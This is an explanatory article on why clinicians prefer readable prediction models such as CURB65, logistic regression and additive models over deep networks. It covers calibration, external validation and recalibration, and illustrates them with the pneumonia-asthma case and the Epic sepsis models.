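# White-Box Models and Deep Learning in Medicine: Why Practitioners Prefer Models They Can Read, and What That Preference Changes

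## Clinical prediction models, and what makes one white-box or black-box

A clinical prediction model calculates a risk or a label from data about a patient, such as age, blood pressure or the pixels of a scan, and a clinician then decides how to act on the result. Some of these models are short enough for a doctor to work out on paper. Others, especially deep neural networks, have millions of parameters, and nobody can follow how they get from the patient's data to the result. Many clinicians, biostatisticians and biologists prefer the short models, even where a neural network might predict better.

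Researchers publish many clinical prediction models. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, cite one review that counted 263 in obstetrics alone and another that counted 606 related to covid-19. They advise anyone building a new model to decide, before working with the data, which patients it is for, what outcome it should predict, who will use it and where, and which decision it should inform.

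### A patient with pneumonia

Pneumonia caught outside hospital leads to over 100,000 admissions a year in the UK, and about one in ten of the patients in hospital die (Hatton, Atkin and colleagues, 2026, *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia*). Once a doctor has confirmed the diagnosis, someone has to decide whether to treat the patient in hospital or at home. Most patients would rather be at home, where they also avoid hospital infections, but they can get worse there with nobody watching.

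For adults assessed in hospital for community-acquired pneumonia, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends clinical judgement together with the CURB65 score. The doctor gives one point for each of five findings: confusion, blood urea over 7 mmol per litre, 30 or more breaths a minute, low blood pressure, and age 65 or over. A total of 0 or 1 means a risk of death below 3%, and NICE suggests considering discharge home. A total of 2 means a risk of 3% to 15%. A total of 3 or more means a risk above 15%, and NICE suggests considering a hospital bed.

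A 70-year-old man with a urea of 9, 24 breaths a minute, normal blood pressure and a clear head scores 2 on CURB65, one point for age and one for urea. The options at that score range from a virtual ward, where hospital staff monitor him at home, to admission. With a urea of 6 he would have scored 1, and the guideline would have pointed towards treatment at home. The doctor can see how the total was reached and what it leaves out. CURB65 does not count blood oxygen, heart failure or cancer, all of which count in the Pneumonia Severity Index, a longer score that American guidelines recommend. So a doctor whose patient scores 1 but has blue lips knows that the lips played no part in the total, and can overrule it.

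A program that adds up the score and shows it to the doctor is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. The term also covers programs that look up guidelines and programs that run neural networks.

### A few weights or millions

CURB65 gives every finding the same weight, whereas logistic regression, the usual statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates the weights from data. The developer starts with records of past patients and their outcomes, and the fitting procedure gives each input a weight, such as an amount for every year of age or every unit of urea. For a new patient, the model multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to a starting constant and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 100%. A model with six inputs has only six weights and the constant, so a reader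 can check that each weight moves the risk in a sensible direction and work out how much of a patient's risk comes from age.

A deep neural network does much of the same arithmetic, but repeats it through many layers. Given a chest X-ray, the first layer computes a large set of weighted sums of the pixel brightnesses, then puts each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The next layer computes weighted sums of those results, and so on until the last layer produces a single number. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known outcomes. Hardly any of the weights corresponds to something a doctor has a word for. The developer can print out every one and still not know why the model rated this patient as high risk. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, attributes this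 difficulty to recursion, since each layer works on the output of the layer before.

A white-box model is a model whose calculation a person can read and follow from inputs to output. Examples include logistic regression, point scores such as CURB65, and small decision trees (short chains of yes-or-no questions). *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) calls such models glass-box and offers a practical test, which is whether the user can trace back every prediction. A black-box model fails this test because its calculation is too complex to follow or its owner keeps it secret.

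Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model itself reaches its output. A single decision tree is easy to read, but a random forest combines the answers of a great many trees and is hard to read as a whole, although each tree would be easy to read on its own. Even a logistic regression becomes hard to follow as its inputs multiply. Nasarian, Alizadehsani and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare*, call models in between gray-box and concede that a clear boundary is hard to draw. Rudin doubts that any all-purpose definition of interpretability exists, because what makes a model readable depends on the field. For tables of patient data, though, she considers the number of inputs a useful guide, reasoning that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

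Explanation tools account for a trained black-box model's output, for example with a bar chart of the inputs that contributed most to one prediction, but they don't make the model itself easier to follow.

### Simple models that nobody can read

A model can be a black box because it is complex or because it is secret, and a secret model might be easy to read if it were published. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that judges in American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors, but experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that outsiders could interpret it if the company released it. The score does not account for how serious the current crime is, so judges must add that themselves, and Rudin thinks many of them may not know it is missing. A doctor using CURB65, by contrast, can see that the score leaves out oxygen.

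In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a penalized logistic regression, which discourages large weights. This is one of the most readable types of model in medicine, but Epic's model was proprietary, and a nurse who saw a score between 0 and 100 had no published equation to check it against. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Its 2022 successor is also proprietary, and it is more complex because it combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations still had the old one.

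The two sources of opacity call for different remedies. Epic could have turned its 2018 model into a white box by publishing the weights. Publishing a deep network's weights would let other engineers run and test it, but it would not help the doctor reading the output. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, counts technical illiteracy as a further form of opacity. This form depends on the reader. A regression equation that a biostatistician understands at a glance may mean nothing to a colleague who has never seen one, so even a white-box model is readable only to people with some training.

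### AUC, calibration and external validation

A model can be perfectly readable and wrong. Statisticians check predictions in two main ways, and they check them again on new patients.

The most common measure is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Suppose two out of ten pneumonia patients die. Pairing each of them with each of the eight survivors gives 16 pairs. If the model gave the patient who died the higher risk in 12 of those pairs, its AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

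AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC at 0.75, but a doctor who sends home everyone with a risk below 3% would then send home many more people. Calibration would change too, because it is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Of 100 patients given a 20% risk, about 20 should have the outcome. If only 10 do, the model overstates the risk.

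*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) shows how poor calibration can lead to more people being offered treatment. Two British models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, had AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776 in a test on 2 million patients, so NICE Framingham was slightly better at ranking patients by risk. But it overestimated their risk, whereas QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. The difference is due to miscalibration, which the AUC does not measure. Yet calibration is the measure that machine-learning studies in medicine most often leave out, according to the appraisals collected in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery.

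External validation means testing a model on patients from places or times other than those it was built on. A developer's own test tends to make a model look better than it is, especially when the model has many weights and few patients to learn them from. Such a model fits chance patterns in its first dataset, which is called overfitting. Splitting one hospital's records at random and testing on the held-back part is not external validation, though *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review of models for gallbladder surgery, points out that some researchers call it that. Definitions vary, and Efthimiou and colleagues class even a test on later patients from the same source as internal, so it helps to check what a study means by the term.

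Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first sepsis model, but the model did worse in outside tests. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three independent studies covering 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. Single sites ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. Wong and colleagues suspect that one cause of the gap was the use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics often suspects infection already, so the model's predictions partly reflected the doctor's own opinion.

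Wong and colleagues tested the tree-based successor at four American health systems, where it had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. The added complexity may not explain all of the improvement, because Epic had also addressed known design faults and every site had tuned the new model on its own past patients. Even after tuning, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those thresholds, a patient scoring 20 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

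Prediction models commonly perform worse on new patients. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, reports that AUCs often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in outside patients, and that only a third of the studies had tested their models on such patients.

### Who wants what, and how to tell whether they get it

Practitioners who prefer white-box models want different things from them. A bedside clinician needs to know when to overrule the output for a particular patient. Clinicians also ask about the model as a whole. Röber and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists using a prostate cancer diagnosis tool wanted to know what data it had been trained on and how conservative its decisions were. A biostatistician worries about calibration and whether the dataset is large enough for the number of weights in the model. Efthimiou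 and colleagues warn that machine-learning models need samples several times larger than standard statistical models do.

A laboratory biologist may have no patient and want to learn which gene or protein drives a disease. Reading the model is only a first step toward that, because an input can predict an outcome without causing it. Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. Hospital committees, which choose what to install, have to consider staff time and local performance. With the newer Epic model, nurses and doctors would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, and publishing every weight would not reduce that burden.

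"Prefer" is also a loose word that can refer to acceptance, reliance or adoption. Acceptance is clinicians' stated trust in a system or their stated willingness to use it. Reliance is what they do with its advice on a case. For example, a doctor who had planned to send a patient home but admits him because the software advised it has relied on the software. If the advice was wrong, that is over-reliance. Adoption is routine use in care, as seen in purchases, installations and use on the wards.

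Acceptance and adoption don't always occur together. The 11 Dutch clinicians whom Röber and colleagues interviewed were mostly positive about developing AI tools for their work, but all said that very little AI decision support had reached it. The group was small and probably leaned towards people with strong views on the subject. The first Epic sepsis model was very widely adopted, but that doesn't show whether the staff who received its alerts trusted them or acted on them.

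CURB65 suggests that readability is not enough to get a model used. It is about as white-box as a model can be, and national guidelines recommend it. Yet Hatton and colleagues report that the vast majority of doctors cannot recall it and that staff record it for only about a quarter of patients at first review. Actual use could be higher, because some doctors may weigh the same findings without writing down a total. In the United States, hospitals brought in software that calculated an electronic version of the score automatically, which made it scarcely more readable but meant nobody had to remember it. Emergency departments then treated significantly more pneumonia patients without admitting them.

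Interpretability may affect what clinicians say about a model, what they do with its advice on a case, and what hospitals deploy. Evidence about one of these cannot stand in for evidence about the others. A survey in which doctors ask for readable models measures acceptance, but it doesn't show how those doctors would use a risk score when treating a patient.

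## How white-box models work: logistic regression, point scores and additive models

To check a white-box model, a reader has to know what its numbers mean. In logistic regression and its close relatives, these numbers are amounts on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 25% risk of death means odds of 0.25/0.75, or 1 to 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk has to stay between 0 and 100%, but log-odds can take any value, so a model can add up any number of contributions and still predict a risk within that range.

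### Logistic regression step by step

With *p* for the patient's risk, *x* for the inputs and β for the weights, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

The constant β₀ is the intercept. Adding up the right-hand side gives a total, *L*, and the risk is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

A total of 0 converts to a risk of 50%, a total of −2 to 12%, and a total of −4 to 1.8%.

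Here is an invented model of death from pneumonia, with invented weights:

log-odds = −5.0 + 0.04 × age + 1.1 if the patient is confused

A confused 70-year-old has a score of −5.0 + 2.8 + 1.1 = −1.1, which converts to a risk of 25%. Without confusion, the same patient has a score of −2.2 and a risk of 10%. The odds are 1 to 9 without confusion and 1 to 3 with it, so confusion triples them. This factor of 3 is *e* raised to the weight for confusion, 1.1, and is called the odds ratio. Medical papers often print odds ratios instead of weights. Each year of age multiplies the odds by 1.04, and ten years multiply them by about 1.5.

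An odds ratio is the same for every patient, but the relative change in risk varies. In the invented model, confusion raises a 30-year-old's risk of death from 2.2% to 6.3%, nearly triple, but a 90-year-old's from 20% to 43%, only about double. A doctor who reads "odds ratio 3" as "three times as likely to die" will overstate the effect in the sickest patients.

The weights come from records of past patients. For each patient, the fitting software takes the probability the model gave to the actual outcome and adds the negative natural logarithm of that probability to a total called the logistic loss. If the model gave a man a 25% risk of death, his record adds 1.39 if he died and 0.29 if he lived. The software chooses the weights that make this total smallest.

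### From weights to points

Powers of *e* are hard to work out at the bedside, so developers often turn the weights into points. They choose a unit, divide every weight by it and round to a whole number. If one point in the invented model stands for 0.4 on the log-odds scale, ten years of age are worth 1 point, and confusion, at 1.1/0.4 = 2.75, is worth 3. The confused 70-year-old scores 7 + 3 = 10, and a printed table would convert 10 points to a risk of 27%, close to the 25% from the equation. A confused 79-year-old also scores 10 if the doctor counts only full decades, but for him the equation gives 32%. Most of that error comes from counting age in full decades, and very little from rounding 2.75 up to 3.

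The CURB65 score was built on four fifths of a pooled group of 1,068 adults admitted with pneumonia in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Its developers began with an older British rule that contained every item except age, and used logistic regression to look for findings that added to it. Age of 65 or over multiplied the odds of death by 3.5, and a low level of albumin, a blood protein, by 4.7. They left albumin out because many hospitals could not measure it out of hours. Age got one point, the same as each of the four older items.

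The data could hardly support anything finer than equal points, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of age ran from 1.6 to 8.0. The cut-offs lose more information than the equal points do. A 64-year-old and a 20-year-old both get no points for age, and a urea of 7.1 counts as much as a urea of 40.

Among the patients used to develop the score, 0.7% of those who scored 0 died within 30 days, as did 9% of those who scored 2 and 40% of those who scored 4. Only seven patients scored 5, and one of them died.

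*Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a review of methods, holds that converting a model's weights to whole numbers always loses some accuracy, and advises developers to always publish the weights and intercept. The loss can be small. In *Development and temporal validation of a clinical prediction score*, a study of blood clots after hip-fracture surgery, rounding the weights to 0, 1 or 2 points reduced the AUC from 0.83 to 0.81.

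Cut-offs do more harm when a doctor's patients all fall on the same side of them. Every patient aged 65 or over gets the age point in CURB65, so the score can't use age to distinguish between them. *Development and validation of a new scoring system for prognostic prediction* gives CURB65 an AUC of only 0.672 in pneumonia patients of that age, who were over 80 on average. A newer score with five items, including low blood oxygen and being bedridden, reached 0.809. Its developers designed it for such patients, which gave it an advantage, but it is just as easy to add up, so the weakness of CURB65 in this group is its choice of items, not its use of points.

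Published weights also let outsiders catch mistakes. *Development of a risk score for intramyocardial hemorrhage in elderly STEMI patients* describes a score for bleeding into the heart muscle after a heart attack. The stated rule is to divide each weight by the smallest, 0.70, and round. The score correctly converts weights of 1.08 and 1.81 to 2 and 3 points. But a delay of more than 45 minutes before treatment has a weight of 0.94, which should become 1 point but is listed as 2.

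### Correcting a model for another hospital

CURB65 has a second problem in later patients. *Early identification of severe community-acquired pneumonia* reports 30-day deaths among 1,311 patients with a CURB65 score. The table below groups the paper's counts into the same bands as the original study.

| CURB65 score | Deaths in the original patients | Deaths in the later patients |
|---|---|---|
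| 0 or 1 | under 2% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 18.5% |
| 3 or more | over 19% | 32.5% |

The score still ranks patients correctly, but its predicted risks are far too low for the later group, partly because the original study excluded nursing-home residents, while the later one included people in long-term care and others with frequent hospital contact. Excluding those patients lowers the later study's rates only to 7.9%, 16.6% and 29.4%. A doctor using NICE's band of "less than 3%" for a score of 0 or 1 would greatly underestimate the risk to patients like those in the later study.

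A score can also overestimate risk. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, tested SAPS II, an established intensive care score, on a large American database. SAPS II ranked the patients well, with an AUC of 0.844, but predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred.

Hospitals can correct such errors without building a new model. Suppose the odds of death among a hospital's patients are half what the invented model predicts. The hospital can keep both weights and lower the intercept from −5.0 to −5.7, a change of about 0.7, the natural logarithm of 2. The confused 70-year-old's risk then falls from 25% to 14%.

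If the model also spreads patients out too much or too little, the hospital needs a second number. Its statistician calculates the old total for every local patient and fits a new logistic regression with that total as the only input:

$$L_{\text{new}} = a + b \times L_{\text{old}}$$

*A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains how to read the two results. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A negative intercept means the old model predicts too much risk, and a slope below 1 means its weights are too large for the new patients. Overfitting is a common cause of a low slope.

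Suppose the invented model's local fit gives *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.8. The confused 70-year-old's log-odds go from −1.1 to −0.5 + 0.8 × (−1.1) = −1.38, a risk of 20%. A confused 90-year-old's risk falls from 43% to 32%, while an alert 30-year-old's rises slightly, from 2.2% to 2.8%. The hospital can multiply the correction through and print a new equation, −4.5 + 0.032 × age + 0.88 if confused. The correction doesn't change how patients rank by risk, so the AUC stays the same.

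A hospital could recalibrate a neural network's output with the same two numbers, but a recalibrated white-box model is still a short equation that a doctor can check.

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* applies the procedure to patients who had lung surgery in China. Refitting the intercept of one model moved it from −2.465 to −3.119, which roughly halved the predicted odds of complications. Refitting the slope as well raised all eight weights by about a third. The AUC stayed at about 0.69 both times. Re-estimating every weight raised the AUC only to 0.703 and reversed the sign of one weight. Open-chest surgery, compared with keyhole surgery, raised the predicted risk in the original model but lowered it in the refitted one.

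A two-number correction cannot fix a model whose inputs predict the outcome differently in the new place. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, notes that researchers may then have to re-estimate individual weights. That requires data from more local patients than the two-number correction does.

### One curve for each input

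A single weight for age makes log-odds climb at the same rate from 20 to 90. Many clinical measurements don't behave like that. Very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous, and one weight can only point in one direction. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight with a curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x_j)$$

The Σ sign means that the model adds one term for each of the *k* inputs. Each curve *f* converts the value of one input into log-odds. To use the model, a doctor reads the log-odds for the patient's age off the age curve, does the same for temperature and each other input, then adds the results to the constant. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

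Some inputs matter in combination. A GA2M, which is a GAM with pairwise interactions, adds a small number of terms that each depend on two inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Readers can view a pair of inputs as a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a GA2M to 14,199 pneumonia patients with 46 inputs. It used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 graphs. The age curve was about −0.25 for patients under 50 and rose to about +0.35 by 85, a difference that nearly doubles the odds of death. The heat map for age and cancer showed risk rising with age in patients without cancer, as expected, but falling with age in patients with cancer. A single age curve added to a single cancer term could not produce this pattern.

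Several methods can fit the curves. Splines, which are smooth joined-up curves, are the traditional choice, but in the pneumonia data they blurred detail that turned out to help prediction. Caruana and colleagues used boosted shallow trees. A shallow tree that sees only age might ask whether the patient is over 66 and, if so, whether the patient is over 85. Its output is a staircase with three steps. Boosting builds a curve out of many such staircases, in a cycle:

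1. Start with the intercept alone, which gives every patient the average risk.
2. Fit a small tree on the first input to the errors that remain, and add a small fraction of it to that input's curve.
3. Do the same for the second input, the third and so on, then return to the first.
4. Repeat for many rounds.

Each tree uses only one input, so all the trees that use age add up to a single step function of age, however many there are. In an ordinary boosted model, each tree can use several inputs, so the total can't be separated into one curve per input.

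Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released a widely available version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, in *InterpretML*. For the best results they recommend 5,000 rounds, each adding only 1% of every new tree. The steps are so small that the order of the inputs hardly matters. They also recommend repeating the fit on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaging the results. The spread between the repeats gives error bars around each curve. A GA2M adds pairs of inputs only after the single curves are finished. The software ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error each could explain, then uses held-back patients to choose how many to keep.

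Caruana and colleagues shift every curve so that it averages zero over the training patients. A value above zero then means more risk than average, and an expert can delete a curve without changing the average prediction.

### How an expert edits a curve

An additive model sums its curves, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. Caruana and colleagues pointed out that a doctor could delete or redraw a misleading asthma term in the pneumonia model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for such edits that shows each curve on screen and lets the user drag, flatten or smooth part of it.

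A physician on the team used the tool to edit a model trained on 26,564 children at a large hospital, with seven measurements and 83 keywords from the recorded complaint as inputs. The temperature curve had a sensible U shape with three odd features. Predicted risk peaked at 96°F (35.6°C), although a child at 95°F should be in no less danger, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The physician also flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F, and removed small dips around 104 to 105.5°F by having the tool force the curve to rise or stay level. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," said the physician, who was concerned that a child whose temperature fell in one of the dips might go untreated.

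The tool recalculates accuracy after each edit, for all patients or for a chosen group such as girls, and keeps a history so that anyone can undo a change. But accuracy on old records cannot show whether these edits were right, because the model predicted whether a child received treatment for sepsis, not whether the child had it. The team suspected that the dip at 103 to 104°F came from doctors who waited to see whether fever medicine worked. If so, flattening the dip makes the model worse at predicting the doctors' decisions but perhaps better at identifying which children are ill. Its measured accuracy would fall because the validation records contain the same doctors' choices, so the case for the edit rests on the physician's knowledge of fever.

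### Scores and trees found by optimisation

A GAM whose curves are staircases with whole-number heights is a point score. Software can search for the best such score directly, so nobody has to round by hand. *FasterRisk* (2022) looks for weights that minimise the logistic loss, where only a few weights may differ from zero and each must be a whole number, for example between −5 and 5. No known method solves large problems of this kind exactly in reasonable time, so FasterRisk approximates the solution in three steps. It first finds a good model with few nonzero weights, without rounding them. It then swaps inputs in and out to collect many other models that are almost as good. Finally, it rounds each model's weights, using a scaling factor chosen to keep the rounded model close to the original fit. The result is a set of scores with about equal accuracy.

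Zhu and colleagues extended the method so that it can limit the number of inputs as well as the number of cut-offs, and a doctor can require, for example, that risk never falls as urea rises. Fitting it to 30,238 intensive-care patients took at most two hours on a laptop. One resulting scorecard uses 15 inputs. It gives no points for age to a patient aged 45 or under and 13 to one over 80. Being on a ventilator adds 9, and a total of 67 means a 50% risk of dying in hospital. On patients from other hospitals, the scorecard had an AUC of 0.859, slightly above that of SAPS II, which uses 17 inputs. Because the method produces many equally good scores, clinicians can reject one that relies on a test their unit seldom orders.

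Mahesh, Du and colleagues used FasterRisk for a decision about surgery in *Risk Factors and Prediction Models for Early and Long-Term Mortality* (2026). Their 20,914 patients had received a left ventricular assist device, a pump implanted to support a failing heart, and 2,221 died within 90 days. The score uses seven facts known before the operation, including age, previous heart surgery and whether the patient was already on a heart-lung machine. It runs from 0 to 12 and converts to a risk by

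$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}-9)/2.734}}$$

A score of 0 means a 3.6% risk of death, 9 means 50% and 12 means 75%, and each extra point multiplies the odds by 1.44. A surgeon can explain this to a patient before the operation. The score is only moderately good at ranking patients by risk, with an AUC of 0.67 on the fifth of patients that the team held out for testing. Those patients came from the same registry, so Mahesh and colleagues call for external validation before hospitals use the score widely.

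Optimisation can improve decision trees too. The usual procedure picks the best first question, then the best question for each branch, and never revises its choices, so an early choice can lead to a poor tree. An optimiser compares whole trees, scoring each by its errors plus a penalty for each leaf (an end point where the tree gives its answer). *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) points out that any GAM with staircase curves can be converted into a tree with at most one level per input. A GAM with three inputs of 4, 3 and 2 steps needs nine numbers, while the equivalent tree can need up to 24 leaves. The tree is easier to follow for one patient, but the GAM's curves are easier to check as a whole.

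### What a weight does not mean

A weight describes how an input is associated with the outcome in the training data, given the other inputs in the model. It doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the input. Caruana and colleagues also fitted a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest contributions were all doses of drugs, among them chemotherapy and a medicine for the nausea it causes. The doses are high because the cancer is severe, so withholding the nausea medicine would not keep that patient out of hospital.

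Missing data can mislead in the same way. In the pneumonia model, patients with no urea result had lower risk, presumably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look well. Caruana and colleagues also warn that adding or removing one input and refitting the model would change the curves for the others. The reversed weight for open-chest surgery in the Chinese lung patients more likely reflects which patients surgeons chose for it, or chance, than a medical discovery.

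When two inputs carry nearly the same information, the data cannot show how to divide the credit between them. Urea and creatinine both rise as the kidneys fail. If they always rose together, on the same scale, a model with a weight of 1.0 on urea and none on creatinine would make the same predictions as one with 0.5 on each. A reader of the first model would wrongly conclude that creatinine is irrelevant. Sparse scores make this mistake especially easy because they keep one of the pair and drop the other. The Explainable Boosting Machine adjusts for one input at a time, in tiny steps, so it tends to split the credit between them. This makes the curves more stable, but the split is still a convention of the method.

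The problem also appears in real data, for another of the readmission patients. The model gave this patient a 93% risk, and the four largest contributions came from the counts of hospital stays, which were 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. Together they added 1.11 to the log-odds, enough to triple the odds. The counts overlap, since a stay last month appears in all four, so there is no good way to say how much of the risk comes from the past year alone.

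That model, with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, also strains the idea of a white box. Caruana and colleagues consider it surprisingly intelligible because they can sort the terms by their effect on a given patient, and usually fewer than 100 matter. The sorted list is exact, since the contributions add up to the prediction. But a doctor who reads the top six terms has not checked the other 4,450, and a fault among them as dangerous as the asthma term could go unnoticed until it affected a patient. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) acknowledges that such models become much less transparent once they have hundreds or thousands of terms, even though each term is still a simple graph.

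## Why practitioners prefer models they can read

Advocates of white-box models in medicine often cite a study of pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a programme called Cost-Effective HealthCare funded researchers at several institutions to test whether machine learning could predict which patients would die. Doctors could then save money by admitting high-risk patients and treating the others at home. The researchers hoped to test a model in a clinical trial. Caruana, who had worked on the project, described it with colleagues in 2015.

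The team trained several kinds of model, and neural networks performed best. On one dataset the network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second, its lead was only about 0.02. The team still judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead.

The doubt came from another method, a program that learned if-then rules. Its rules were less accurate than the networks, but people could read them, and one rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. Doctors expect the opposite, but the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than the others.

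A model with the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death predicts well for asthmatics who get intensive care, but it is dangerous for deciding who needs that care. Suppose asthma had a weight of −0.7 in a logistic regression (an invented figure). A man whose other findings put his predicted risk of death at 5% would drop to 2.5% because of his asthma. NICE suggests considering discharge home when the risk is below 3%.

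The team could have tried to correct the networks by retraining them without asthmatic patients or by removing asthma from the inputs, although wheezing was also an input and might carry some of the same information. It could also have relabeled every asthmatic as having died, but that would treat intensive care and death as the same outcome. The team was put off by the errors it had not found. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, hospitals also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, so a network could learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home.

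### Back to the same records in 2015

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second of these datasets with GAMs and GA2Ms. Of its 14,199 patients, 1,542 (10.9%) died. They trained each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. To predict readmission, they trained on 195,901 patients and tested on 100,823 from the following year.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
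|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On the pneumonia data, the readable additive models were the most accurate, though only 0.014 separated the best model from the worst. The table does not include a neural network, but the network's earlier lead of 0.02 over regression on these records would put it about level with the GA2M. Caruana and colleagues did not return to the dataset where the network had led by 0.09, so it is unknown whether a GA2M would have closed that gap.

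The GA2M also learned the asthma pattern. Its other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, which nobody on the 1990s project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues think the cause may be similar, since these patients may get earlier care and more of it. They would remove or redraw both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

The heart-rate curve exposed a problem with the records. Predicted risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates and flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, a range in which no patient had a recorded rate. For 91% of patients, the recorded rate was 0, apparently because normal and unmeasured values were all coded that way. If a hospital entered a true rate of 80, the model would be using a value that never occurred in its training data.

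Risk also jumped a little at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement, with its changes in health insurance and activity, might explain the first jump. The second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, though they say it could also be an artefact. They assume that boosted trees contain similar jumps, which people don't investigate because they can't see them.

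### The regression made the same mistake

The logistic regression that the 1990s team chose had also learned that asthma lowers risk. The team assumed the networks had too, reasoning that they must have found any pattern the rule learner found, although Caruana and colleagues describe no test of this. The fault lay in the data, which recorded how asthmatics fared after intensive care, so a method that fits those records well will learn that asthmatics do well.

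The usual safeguards would not have caught the misleading asthma pattern. Data from more patients at the same hospitals would only have made the pattern look more certain. External validation would have confirmed it at any hospital that also sent asthmatics to intensive care. Doctors could produce better data by withholding intensive care from some asthmatics at random, but that would be unethical.

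Readability helped the team find and repair the error. They could see the regression's negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number. They could not determine the right number from the records, so the size of the correction was a medical judgement.

Finding the error also took medical knowledge. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors already believed. The patterns for lung disease and chest pain went unnoticed for two decades, even though the first team had readable models. Doctors would probably miss a false pattern that matched their expectations, however carefully they read the model.

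A developer can test a network without reading it by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the two risks. This would have exposed the asthma error quickly, and with 46 inputs the developer could have tested each one. But while a logistic regression gives asthma the same weight for everyone, its effect in a network can change with the patient's age or temperature, so a few trials might miss a problem that affects only some asthmatics. The pneumonia study is therefore a good argument for inspecting a model before use, most thoroughly by reading it, but a weaker argument for refusing every model that people cannot read.

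### Other reasons, and how well they hold up

Clinicians often know things about a patient that are not in the model. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a prototype to 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. It displayed a patient's risk that treatment would fail to control the virus and the inputs that most influenced the prediction. The risk levels were fixed examples, as no model was running during the sessions. The clinicians interpreted the predictions through familiar measures, but stressed that social circumstances were central to how they assessed risk themselves.

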